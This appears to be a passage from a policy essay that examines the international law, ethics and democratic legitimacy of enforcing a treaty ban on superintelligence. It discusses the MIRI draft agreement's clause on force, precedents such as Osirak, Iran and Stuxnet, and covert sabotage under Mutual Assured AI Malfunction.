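Governments usually sign a treaty when they finish negotiating it. Signing confirms the text and obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), ratification is the later act by which a state gives other states its binding consent. Domestic institutions can refuse between signature and ratification. An American president needs the support of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides.

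States sometimes sign treaties and then do not ratify them. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and China has never ratified it. The treaty has still not entered into force. MIRI's proposal would require the same two states to ratify a far more demanding treaty.

Lawyers usually explain the force of consent by comparing a treaty to a promise. Other states plan around it, and a government that gained their cooperation must do its part in return. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding states come from their own free will. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that consent cannot explain everything, because the rule that states must keep their agreements cannot itself rest on an agreement. Customary law also binds a new state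 from its first day, even though it had no chance to object.

Hart's point is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for treaties. Because there is no world legislature, a state's own consent is the clearest sign that it has accepted a particular burden. Where an elected body votes on ratification, citizens also get a say, though how much depends on how well that body represents them.

### The MIRI draft agreement

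Article I of the model treaty by Scher and colleagues (the MIRI draft agreement) commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Each party must also assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures against development in non-parties. Only parties may own or run AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires less of its nuclear-armed members, who promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons.

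Parties ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Further training of an existing model is capped at 10^23 FLOP. The parties also move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into monitored facilities, so that a secret run would be impractically slow.

Article III gives control to an Executive Council whose founding members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the system day to day. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. The limits in force may therefore differ from those a parliament ratified.

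Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the members of the Executive Council agree. The Council must send all parties its proposals and reasons, and it invites them to a review conference every three years, but it can ignore their recommendations. If Brazil's congress ratified the agreement with its cap of 10^24, the United States and China could later rewrite Brazil's main obligations without another vote in that congress. International law permits this, since states may agree in advance on how to amend a treaty, but it is unusual in arms control. An amendment to the NPT, for example, binds only the parties that ratify it. Scher and colleagues chose this procedure because AI changes quickly and a treaty with nearly 200 members would be slow to amend. They also think that requiring US and Chinese agreement would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

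A party that dislikes an amendment can leave under Article XV, but it must give 12 months' notice and claim that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to facilities that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it still faces force if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

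Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for this last rule. It left the NPT in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and then came under UN sanctions. The Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its authority came from North Korea's membership of the United Nations, not from the NPT. The case therefore supports action by the Security Council, but it does not show that the remaining parties to a treaty may attack a former one.

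### How Article XII works

Article XII authorises what the draft calls Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware and facilities.

1. A party has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is conducting activities aimed at superintelligence or imminently intends to.
2. Except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, it tries other measures before force, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
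3. It takes action that is necessary and proportionate, without seeking territory, regime change or resources.
4. At the start, or as soon as security permits, it publishes a statement that gives its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, sets the conditions for stopping and commits it to stop once they are met.
5. It stops when the coalition certifies that the activities have ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware, or when it decides for itself that the threat has abated.
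6. The Executive Council reviews the action. If the Council finds that it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the acting party, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it.

This procedure does not require approval in advance. A single government can weigh the evidence, declare the matter urgent and launch the missiles. Scher and colleagues hope that parties will wait for a ruling under the dispute procedure, whose deadlines are measured in hours and days. But they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

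The exception for urgent cases could also apply so often that the rule about milder measures has no effect. Article XII justifies early force on the grounds that superintelligence is a fast-moving threat to everyone. If that is true, almost every superintelligence project counts as urgent, and a party could skip sanctions whenever it chose.

Article II lowers the standard of evidence by presuming that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intends. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from 2025, took about five times the permitted computation and was nowhere near superintelligence. The presumption is defensible among parties, since they agreed to it and intentions are hard to prove, but applying it to a non-party makes an ordinary commercial project grounds for an attack. The evidence will also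 be poorest in countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues say that reliable checks on what chips are doing will probably require inspectors with physical access at first, and a state that has rejected the agreement is unlikely to let them in.

The Council's review has a more serious flaw. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, but the draft does not define "proactive". If a finding of misuse counts as proactive, the United States and China could each block findings against their own strikes. If it does not count, the draft has no voting rule for such findings. Majority voting would not help, because one vote out of two is not a majority. The Council could more easily find against a smaller party if neither superpower wanted to protect it.

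The accused state could be excluded from the vote. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted this rule, known as "consensus minus one", in 1992 and used it to suspend Yugoslavia. In a Council of two, however, it would make each superpower the sole judge of its main rival, which neither is likely to accept. An independent panel would work better. The version of Article XII on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the parties, while the version by Scher and colleagues does not. Such a report would not overcome a veto, but it might embarrass a member that used one.

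### What international law allows

A state cannot, in law, violate a treaty it has not joined, but Article XII treats non-parties as though they could violate the agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 adds that such a state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly in writing. India, Pakistan and Israel did not breach the NPT by building nuclear weapons, because they had not joined it.

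Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* leaves custom as the one way for a treaty's rules to bind states that did not join. If states generally follow a rule because they think the law requires it, the rule can bind these outsiders too, although a state that objected persistently from the beginning is usually exempt. This takes time and wide agreement. In 1996, half a century after Hiroshima, the International Court of Justice still found no comprehensive customary ban on nuclear weapons.

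The parties can refuse to sell chips to a non-party, since states have wide freedom to withhold sensitive technology, but force needs a separate justification. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The only exceptions are self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", under Article 51, and force authorised by the Security Council under Article 42 (Brookings 2007). Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty. A promise among the parties not to regard a Protective Action as aggression cannot make an unlawful attack on a non-party lawful. The standing threat is also legally doubtful, because the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat to use force is illegal if carrying it out would be.

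Force against a party to the treaty is easier to defend, because a state may consent to foreign military action on its own territory. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can give such consent years in advance and whether later governments can take it back. Article XV depends on that consent lasting even after a state withdraws from the treaty, which is the most doubtful case.

#### Self-defence against a training run

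The MIRI draft agreement relies on Article 51, but training a model is not an armed attack. Many states accept that self-defence also covers an imminent attack. The usual standard comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its force was neither unreasonable nor excessive.

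A training run that lasts for months leaves time for deliberation. Advocates of early action can reply that imminence should mean the last chance to act. When Britain and the United States judge whether an attack is imminent, they already consider whether they will have another opportunity to defend themselves. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last opportunity would come before its developers finished. This is a serious argument for acting against a project that is close to building one, but a poor argument for acting against a run just above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold developers have passed many times without catastrophe.

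A careless laboratory is also not attacking anyone. International law has a separate defence, called necessity, for a state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent peril. Lawyers often cite the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. But that target was a wreck at sea. Necessity does not excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression, so it would not excuse a strike on a data centre in another country.

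#### Authorisation by the Security Council

The Security Council can lawfully bind a state that rejected the MIRI draft agreement, because all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can declare a threat to the peace, impose sanctions and authorise force if sanctions would be inadequate. It has also used Chapter VII to make general rules, as in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which ordered every state to take steps to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. It could order a cap on training in the same way.

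A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The coalition that MIRI imagines would begin with two of the five. It would still need Britain, France and Russia not to object, and it could never get authority to strike one of those three if that state chose to veto the resolution.

An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed the same initial cap of 10^24 FLOP but included no clause on force. Parties would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council and settle their own disputes peacefully. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit clause deters better by giving clear warning and lets drafters limit the power to use force. Both reasons are sensible, but under their Article XII an appeal to the Security Council is only one of several preliminary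 steps, and a party could still act if the Council refused. Requiring the Council's authorisation for strikes on non-parties would make the draft comply with the Charter but put some targets out of reach.

### Osirak and Iran

Past strikes on suspected weapons projects show how far the law restrains states. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce material for nuclear weapons. Israel claimed self-defence and argued that it had to act before Iraq fuelled the reactor, because a later strike would have spread radioactive material. Advocates of a strike on a data centre would make a similar last-chance argument.

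The Security Council rejected it. In Resolution 487, passed unanimously with United States support, the Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It noted that Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty or opened its main facilities to inspection. The Council imposed no sanctions. The strike's effect on Iraq is also disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme on a much larger scale.

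The evidence behind such strikes has sometimes been poor. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) recalls that the United States threatened North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 and struck the Al Shifa chemical plant in Sudan in 1998. American officials said the plant had links to nerve gas, but it made medicines, and the evidence for the claim later looked weak. A data centre presents a similar problem, since the same building can host a bank's records or a forbidden training run.

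Scher and colleagues cite a more recent precedent. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States joined in, striking sites that included the enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran was a party to the NPT, although the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had declared it in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel attacked. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers disagreed, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and US intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not building one. The Security Council did not condemn the strikes, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did.

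Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked it again. Bombing had delayed the programme without settling the dispute. Scher and colleagues note that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it is effective. Precedents also don't show that a measure is lawful. They do suggest that a permanent member of the Security Council, or a state under its protection, can break the law on the use of force and face few consequences. The states attacked in 1981 and 2025 had both joined the relevant treaty, which should worry anyone who hopes to persuade reluctant states to join by promising them safety.

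### Data centres as military targets

The war that began in February 2026 included attacks on data centres. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on 1 March, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost access to banking, payment and delivery services. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

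Lawyers who assessed these attacks mostly set aside whether Iran had the right to use force at all. They applied the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight and binds aggressors and victims equally. It divides all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. If in doubt, the attacker must treat the object as civilian.

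A data centre that processes intelligence or runs military AI for an enemy can meet this test, but there is no public evidence that the Gulf sites did so. Iranian state television said the purpose of the attacks was to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy forces. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, points out that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking it, and may not bomb a building to find out what it does. She adds that cloud companies move work between sites in ways outsiders cannot easily follow. Moffet and Travers think the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, holds that data centres should not count as lawful targets at all.

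Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. On the dominant view, military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. An attacker must still avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but states disagree about which harm counts. The United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian parts of the same building, while the International Committee of the Red Cross does.

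These rules fit a strike against superintelligence badly, because they concern an object's contribution to an enemy's military action and not the risk of an accident that might kill everyone. A laboratory about to create a superintelligence for commercial reasons could therefore be a protected civilian object. The attacker might argue that the finished system would have military uses, since an object's intended future use can count. But Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that a claim about intended use requires reliable evidence of what the enemy intends, and that a mere capacity for military use is not enough.

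A much less dangerous site could be a lawful target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data centre could become targetable if it was currently training a language model for military operations, for instance by improving how the model classifies objects. Past training would not make it targetable. The legality of bombing an AI project could thus depend on a military contract unrelated to the attacker's reason for bombing it.

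Article XII would not change these rules. It requires parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This standard is looser than the law of armed conflict, so a party that relied on it could commit a war crime. A missile strike would also be an act of war even if the parties called it protective. Klonowska and Schmitt note that Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain began an international armed conflict with both states. A Protective Action that used bombs would also begin one, and the target could then attack military objectives in the country that struck it.

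### Preventive force with accountability

In 2004, the year after the United States invaded Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to control preventive force in *The Preventive Use of Force*. They defined it as military action against harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. They thought it could be justified, but only within institutions that protect weak states from unjustified attacks while avoiding unacceptable risks from inaction.

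Under their scheme, a state that wants to act must first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body evaluate the operation afterwards. That body checks whether the state's claims were accurate and its use of force was proportionate. It also examines the claims of the states that opposed the operation, and either side can face sanctions if the findings go against it. If the Security Council blocks the proposal, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability rules.

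Buchanan and Keohane anticipated the problem that Article XII leaves open, which is that a permanent member of the Security Council could use force and then veto a finding against itself. They suggested that the Council decide beforehand to treat votes on the impartial body's membership, report and penalties as procedural, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They adapted this idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck. Because a strong state might also refuse to pay compensation, they suggested that it could place assets in escrow before acting, as the 1981 settlement of the US-Iran hostage crisis had provided.

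| | Article XII of the MIRI draft agreement | Buchanan and Keohane's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before force | None required | From the Security Council or, if it refuses, a coalition of democracies |
| Evidence | The acting party judges it and publishes a statement | The state presents it to other states before acting |
| Later review | By the Executive Council, initially the US and China | By an impartial body |
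| Can the state that used force block a finding? | Probably, if it sits on the Council | No, if the Security Council treats the vote as procedural |
| Penalties | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions or Protective Actions | Sanctions, with compensation possibly held in escrow |
| Are opponents of force accountable? | No | Yes |

Buchanan and Keohane criticized Article 51 of the UN Charter for letting a state that uses force report on itself, with no criteria for judging the report and no penalties for a bad one. Article XII improves on this by including both, but the attacker still gives the first account of what happened. Its drafters could add an impartial panel and an escrow, perhaps with computer chips as collateral, without giving up their ban.

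Prior approval would be harder to adopt, because a Security Council debate takes time and warns the target, which might hide its chips or hurry its work. The scheme also depends on checking afterwards whether the threat was real, and its inventors had no reason to consider a threat that could not be checked. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors looked for the weapons Washington had described and did not find them. After a strike on a data centre, an impartial body might establish how large the training run was, but not whether the finished model would have killed everyone. Penalties for opponents of a strike have a similar weakness, because if they blocked it and were wrong about extinction, nobody would survive to penalise them.

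*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a moral critique of the scheme, disputes Buchanan and Keohane's view that preventive force may sometimes be justified. Better procedures leave at least one moral problem unsolved, because the target state may not yet have done anything that makes it liable to attack. Criminal law offers one possible answer, since it punishes conspiracy to murder even when nobody has been hurt, but AI developers, unlike conspirators, generally intend to make something useful rather than to cause harm. Recklessness is a better comparison, because a driver who speeds through a crowd may intend no harm and still lose the right not to be stopped. Whether the comparison applies to an AI project depends on how dangerous the project is, which is disputed.

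The coalition of democracies is the option least suited to superintelligence. Brookings' *Preventive War a Useful Tool* supports such a coalition because a joint decision by elected governments would carry more legitimacy than a decision by any one of them. A government that could not persuade its democratic peers, as happened over Iraq, should pause. This is good advice for the United States, but a ban on superintelligence needs China's participation, and China would have no vote in the coalition and would probably see it as a hostile alliance.

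Buchanan and Keohane later suggested a scheme based on consent, in which a democracy would authorise chosen partners in advance to intervene if violence overthrew its government. A legitimate government could revoke the permission at any time. A 2011 reply in Ethics & International Affairs objected that nearly all major humanitarian crises since the Cold War had occurred in non-democracies, where the scheme would not operate. A superintelligence treaty has the same difficulty, because the states that most readily accept enforcement are the least likely to need it. The MIRI draft agreement deals with this by extending the use of force to non-parties and by making consent irrevocable for states that leave, but both provisions give up the consent that made the treaty attractive.

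### Undemocratic and coerced ratification

Even if every state ratifies the treaty, critics can question whether the people of those states consented. China is a one-party state, and many other governments whose cooperation the ban would need do not hold free elections. An autocrat's ratification creates the same legal duty as a parliament's, but it gives no say to the researchers who would lose their work or the citizens who would live under the new monitoring.

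Pressure weakens consent further. Scher and colleagues expect US and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, including reluctant ones, with the help of security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. Article XII adds the possibility of force. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. A small country that ratified the agreement to avoid an airstrike could therefore argue that its ratification was invalid. Sanctions do not void a treaty. Some developing states wanted economic pressure to do so as well, but the conference that drafted the Convention only adopted a declaration condemning such pressure.

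Defenders of state consent can reasonably reply that no global electorate exists, and that allowing only democracies to make binding treaties would exclude China and so make a worldwide ban impossible. Such a rule would also discredit most existing arms control, including the Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those agreements restrained the Soviet government, and few people would say that Soviet citizens were worse off because nobody had asked them. An unelected government can protect an interest that its people plainly share, such as staying alive.

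This reply works best when a government limits its own conduct. It is less convincing when a government cites the treaty to justify tighter restrictions on its citizens, and weaker still when it is used to help authorise force abroad. Suppose a democratic parliament debates the MIRI draft agreement, hears the evidence and votes against joining. If the United States and China then bomb a data centre in that country, they override a decision with a stronger democratic basis than their own. They could answer that the parliament had voted to risk the lives of billions of foreigners, who had no vote there either.

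## Covert sabotage by states

A government that wanted to stop a foreign AI project could also sabotage it secretly and deny involvement. This is harder to judge than a firebombing or an open airstrike because public officials carry it out, sometimes with their legislature's knowledge, but hide it from the target and from their own voters. Secrecy also removes the predictability that Yudkowsky valued most in lawful force.

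### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that great powers will not let a rival reach superintelligence alone. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

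*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state that alone had a superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that those rivals could not trust its promise to leave them in peace. They would therefore threaten to disrupt any attempt to build one, which they could do because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, a fragile supply of chips and laboratories with poor security. A state that expects its project to fail has less reason to race. Rivals would most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on acting before the rival succeeds.

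The authors arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder:

1. Covert sabotage of the AI project.
2. Overt cyberattacks.
3. Physical attacks on data centres.
4. Wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal, accepts that starting at the bottom gives the target a chance to back down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a dynamic between states, not calling for attacks. This is hard to reconcile with their article in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which says the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the proposal mixes a prediction with a recommendation. A reply posted under their article concedes the point and separates the prediction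 that states can and will cripple each other's projects from the recommendation that they should keep those projects vulnerable. The recommendation makes sense only if some attacks would be acceptable, so it needs a legal and moral defence that a prediction does not.

### Stuxnet and the threshold of force

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium. Journalists traced it to a secret American and Israeli programme that began under President George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama, but neither government has officially admitted a role. The software also spread to tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. MIRI estimates it affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

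If an operation like this counts as a use of force, the UN Charter generally prohibits it. Most lawyers decide whether it does by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, and that some thought it serious enough to be an armed attack. But Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen's *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute, notes that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force. That includes Iran, which would have come under pressure to retaliate if it had.

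Corn and Jensen consider how the law would apply if the United States sabotaged China's AI development. They think an operation that corrupted data without breaking anything would probably fall below the threshold of force. Much of the first step on the MAIM ladder would therefore come under the looser rules on peacetime interference.

### Non-intervention

The International Court of Justice explained the duty of non-intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for the Contra rebels and the CIA's secret mining of Nicaraguan harbours. A state breaks this duty when it coerces another state over matters the other may decide for itself, such as its economic system. A country that has not joined a treaty on superintelligence may decide its own AI policy, so a legal dispute over sabotaging its AI projects would mostly be about whether the sabotage was coercive.

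For Corn and Jensen, coercion depends on what the saboteur intends. Sabotage may qualify if the United States means to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China. This is awkward for MAIM, because a saboteur who gives fair warning may be in a worse legal position than one who gives none. A government that orders its rival to stop automating AI research, and damages the rival's computers until it does, is plainly trying to dictate policy. It has a better chance of escaping the rule if it causes a fault and says nothing, because the target never learns that anyone wants it to change course. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, reaches a similar result even under Britain's fairly broad version of the rule, since secretly corrupting a model's training data leaves a state free to choose its own policy.

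Iran's enrichment programme had less protection, because the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend it in 2006. But the Council had imposed sanctions to enforce that order and had not authorised sabotage.

### Sovereignty as a rule or a principle

Lawyers also disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate sovereignty when it coerces nobody. If sovereignty is a rule, a state breaks it by interfering with computers on another state's territory. If it is only a principle, a state can breach the rules it helps to explain, such as non-intervention, but not sovereignty itself. Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University, identifies three groups of opinion that would judge the same operation differently.

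| Position | Main supporters | Damage to centrifuges, as at Natanz | Hidden corruption of an AI model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access violates sovereignty | France, the African Union | Violation | Violation |
| Only physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions violates it | The second *Tallinn Manual*, Japan, most Western states | Violation | Disputed, and hard to prove until the model misbehaves |
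| International law does not yet contain such a rule for cyberspace | The United Kingdom | No violation on this ground, though perhaps an unlawful use of force | No violation on this ground |

The United States accepts that a cyber operation may break international law in some circumstances, but it has avoided saying whether violating another state's sovereignty is unlawful in itself. According to Kurosaki, this leaves American intelligence agencies free to enter foreign networks, but it also leaves the United States without a clear legal complaint when foreign agencies copy or corrupt American models. Under MAIM, each power would want to sabotage its rivals and also to condemn them for doing the same.

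Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest position, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage once they grasp how dangerous superintelligence is. Secrecy makes it less likely that such a shift would change the law. The *Nicaragua* judgment held that a state weakens a customary rule by claiming a right to depart from it, not merely by breaking it. A state that denies its sabotage claims no such right, so it leaves the rule unchanged. Governments that wanted to make this kind of sabotage lawful would have to defend it openly.

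### Countermeasures

A state that has suffered an unlawful act may respond with a countermeasure, meaning an act that would otherwise be unlawful. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions. A countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the wrongdoer comply with its obligations. It should also be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must normally demand compliance and give notice first, although it may act without notice when it urgently needs to protect its rights. Britain denies that notice is always necessary, because it could expose a secret capability.

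MAIM fails at an earlier stage, because it requires an unlawful act to respond to. Corn and Jensen conclude that, in most cases, China's AI research is not an unlawful intervention. An advocate of sabotage might rely instead on a state's duty to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries. An arbitration between the United States and Canada established that duty in the 1930s and 1940s, after fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in Washington State. But no court has applied it to a training run, and the fumes had already done damage that the arbitrators could assess.

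If a state tried to build superintelligence after promising in a treaty not to, the other parties could cite the breach, demand that it stop, and perhaps lawfully disrupt the project without force. Stuxnet shows how hard it would be to justify sabotage even then. The United States could have argued that Iran had broken its nuclear safeguards obligations, but it would have had to admit the operation and explain how destroying centrifuges was neither forcible nor irreversible.

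### Kant's publicity test

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. He reasoned that if someone must hide their principle because everyone would resist it, it must threaten everyone unjustly.

One of his examples resembles MAIM. He considered whether weaker states might together attack a neighbouring power that had grown strong enough to frighten them but had not yet harmed them. He thought not, because if they announced this principle, the stronger power would strike first and bring on the disaster they feared.

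Kant's test applies to the principle behind an act, so the act itself can stay secret until it is carried out. Police can publish the rule that drug dealing is a crime, even though a raid on a drug gang would fail if they announced it beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja could likewise publish the rule that states will disrupt fully automated AI research, without announcing each act of sabotage. They need to publish it, since an unknown threat deters nobody. Their proposal therefore does better on Kant's test than most covert action.

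A policy of threatening sabotage passes Kant's publicity test only if a rival that hears the threat would hold back or negotiate. If the rival would instead hide its computers or attack first, announcing the policy defeats its purpose. Kant held that a policy that fails the test is unjust, but he warned that one that passes may still be unjust, because an overwhelmingly powerful state can announce what it likes without fear of resistance.

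### What secrecy keeps from the target, voters and courts

Engineers whose training run fails may blame a software bug, in which case the sabotage has harmed them without giving them any reason to change what they are doing. If they do suspect sabotage, they may not know which government was responsible or which of their activities provoked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the attacker. That may be true of deterrence, but a target that cannot identify its attacker cannot negotiate with it or claim compensation from it. The *Nicaragua* judgment treated the United States' failure to warn shipping where the mines were as a separate wrong.

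The saboteur's own citizens are in a similar position. Americans learned about Stuxnet from the press, years after the programme began, so they had no chance to debate or vote on it. Investigators then looked into the leak rather than the programme, and in 2016 General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to lying to them about his contacts with journalists. Obama pardoned him the following January.

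Courts can offer little help even when a government acts openly. The owners of the Al Shifa medicine factory, which American missiles destroyed in 1998, sued the United States for compensation and for calling them associates of terrorists. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, ruling that judges may not second-guess a president's decision to launch such a strike. Openness still let the owners, journalists and foreign governments dispute the evidence in public, which they could not have done without knowing who fired the missiles.

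### Legislative oversight

Legislatures can authorise and supervise programmes that they cannot discuss in public. In the United States, a 1991 law requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding, which may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or federal statutes. The president must report the finding to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit the report to eight congressional leaders. The committees cannot veto an operation, but Congress can refuse to fund it. Secret military cyber operations follow a separate procedure, with reports to the armed services committees.

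The mining of Nicaragua's harbours shows both the use and the limits of this kind of control. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, protested to the CIA's director in 1984 that the agency had not properly informed him. Later that year Congress cut off funds for the Contras. Officials in the Reagan administration then supported them with secret money from other sources, including arms sales to Iran, and the resulting scandal led to the 1991 law.

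Oversight of this kind gives a covert programme some democratic authority, because voters chose the representatives who examined it. But none of those representatives represents the citizens of the target state, and they cannot explain their decision to their own voters or freely ask outside scientists whether a foreign AI project is dangerous. The limit on consulting scientists matters more for superintelligence than for most covert action, because experts disagree widely about the danger. Congress could partly remedy this by giving security clearances to a panel that included both sceptics and people who fear extinction.

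A government can also publish its policy and keep only the operations secret. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that a democracy may keep secrets if its citizens can openly debate and decide which kinds of secrets to allow. Britain's National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive cyber operations, published the principles behind its work in 2023 without describing particular missions. A government that adopted MAIM could go further and state which AI activities it would disrupt, which officials could approve an operation, and when it would disclose what it had done. It could also rule out operations that endanger lives. The target would then know what conduct to avoid without knowing when or how the saboteur would act.

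Undercover policing follows this pattern, but an undercover investigation usually ends in an open trial, where the defence can challenge the evidence. Covert operations abroad rarely end in one, so a published policy on them would have to provide for some later review instead.

### Whether hidden action prevents escalation

Secrecy can also keep a conflict small. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argued that rival governments often know about each other's covert operations and stay silent, because publicity would create pressure to retaliate. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that it believed was a nuclear reactor, and did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not strike back.

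American analysts have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes urges US policymakers to simulate a crisis and work out when and how they could keep China from building human-level AI. Wilkins (2026) quotes his view, in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, that cyberattacks on such a system "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

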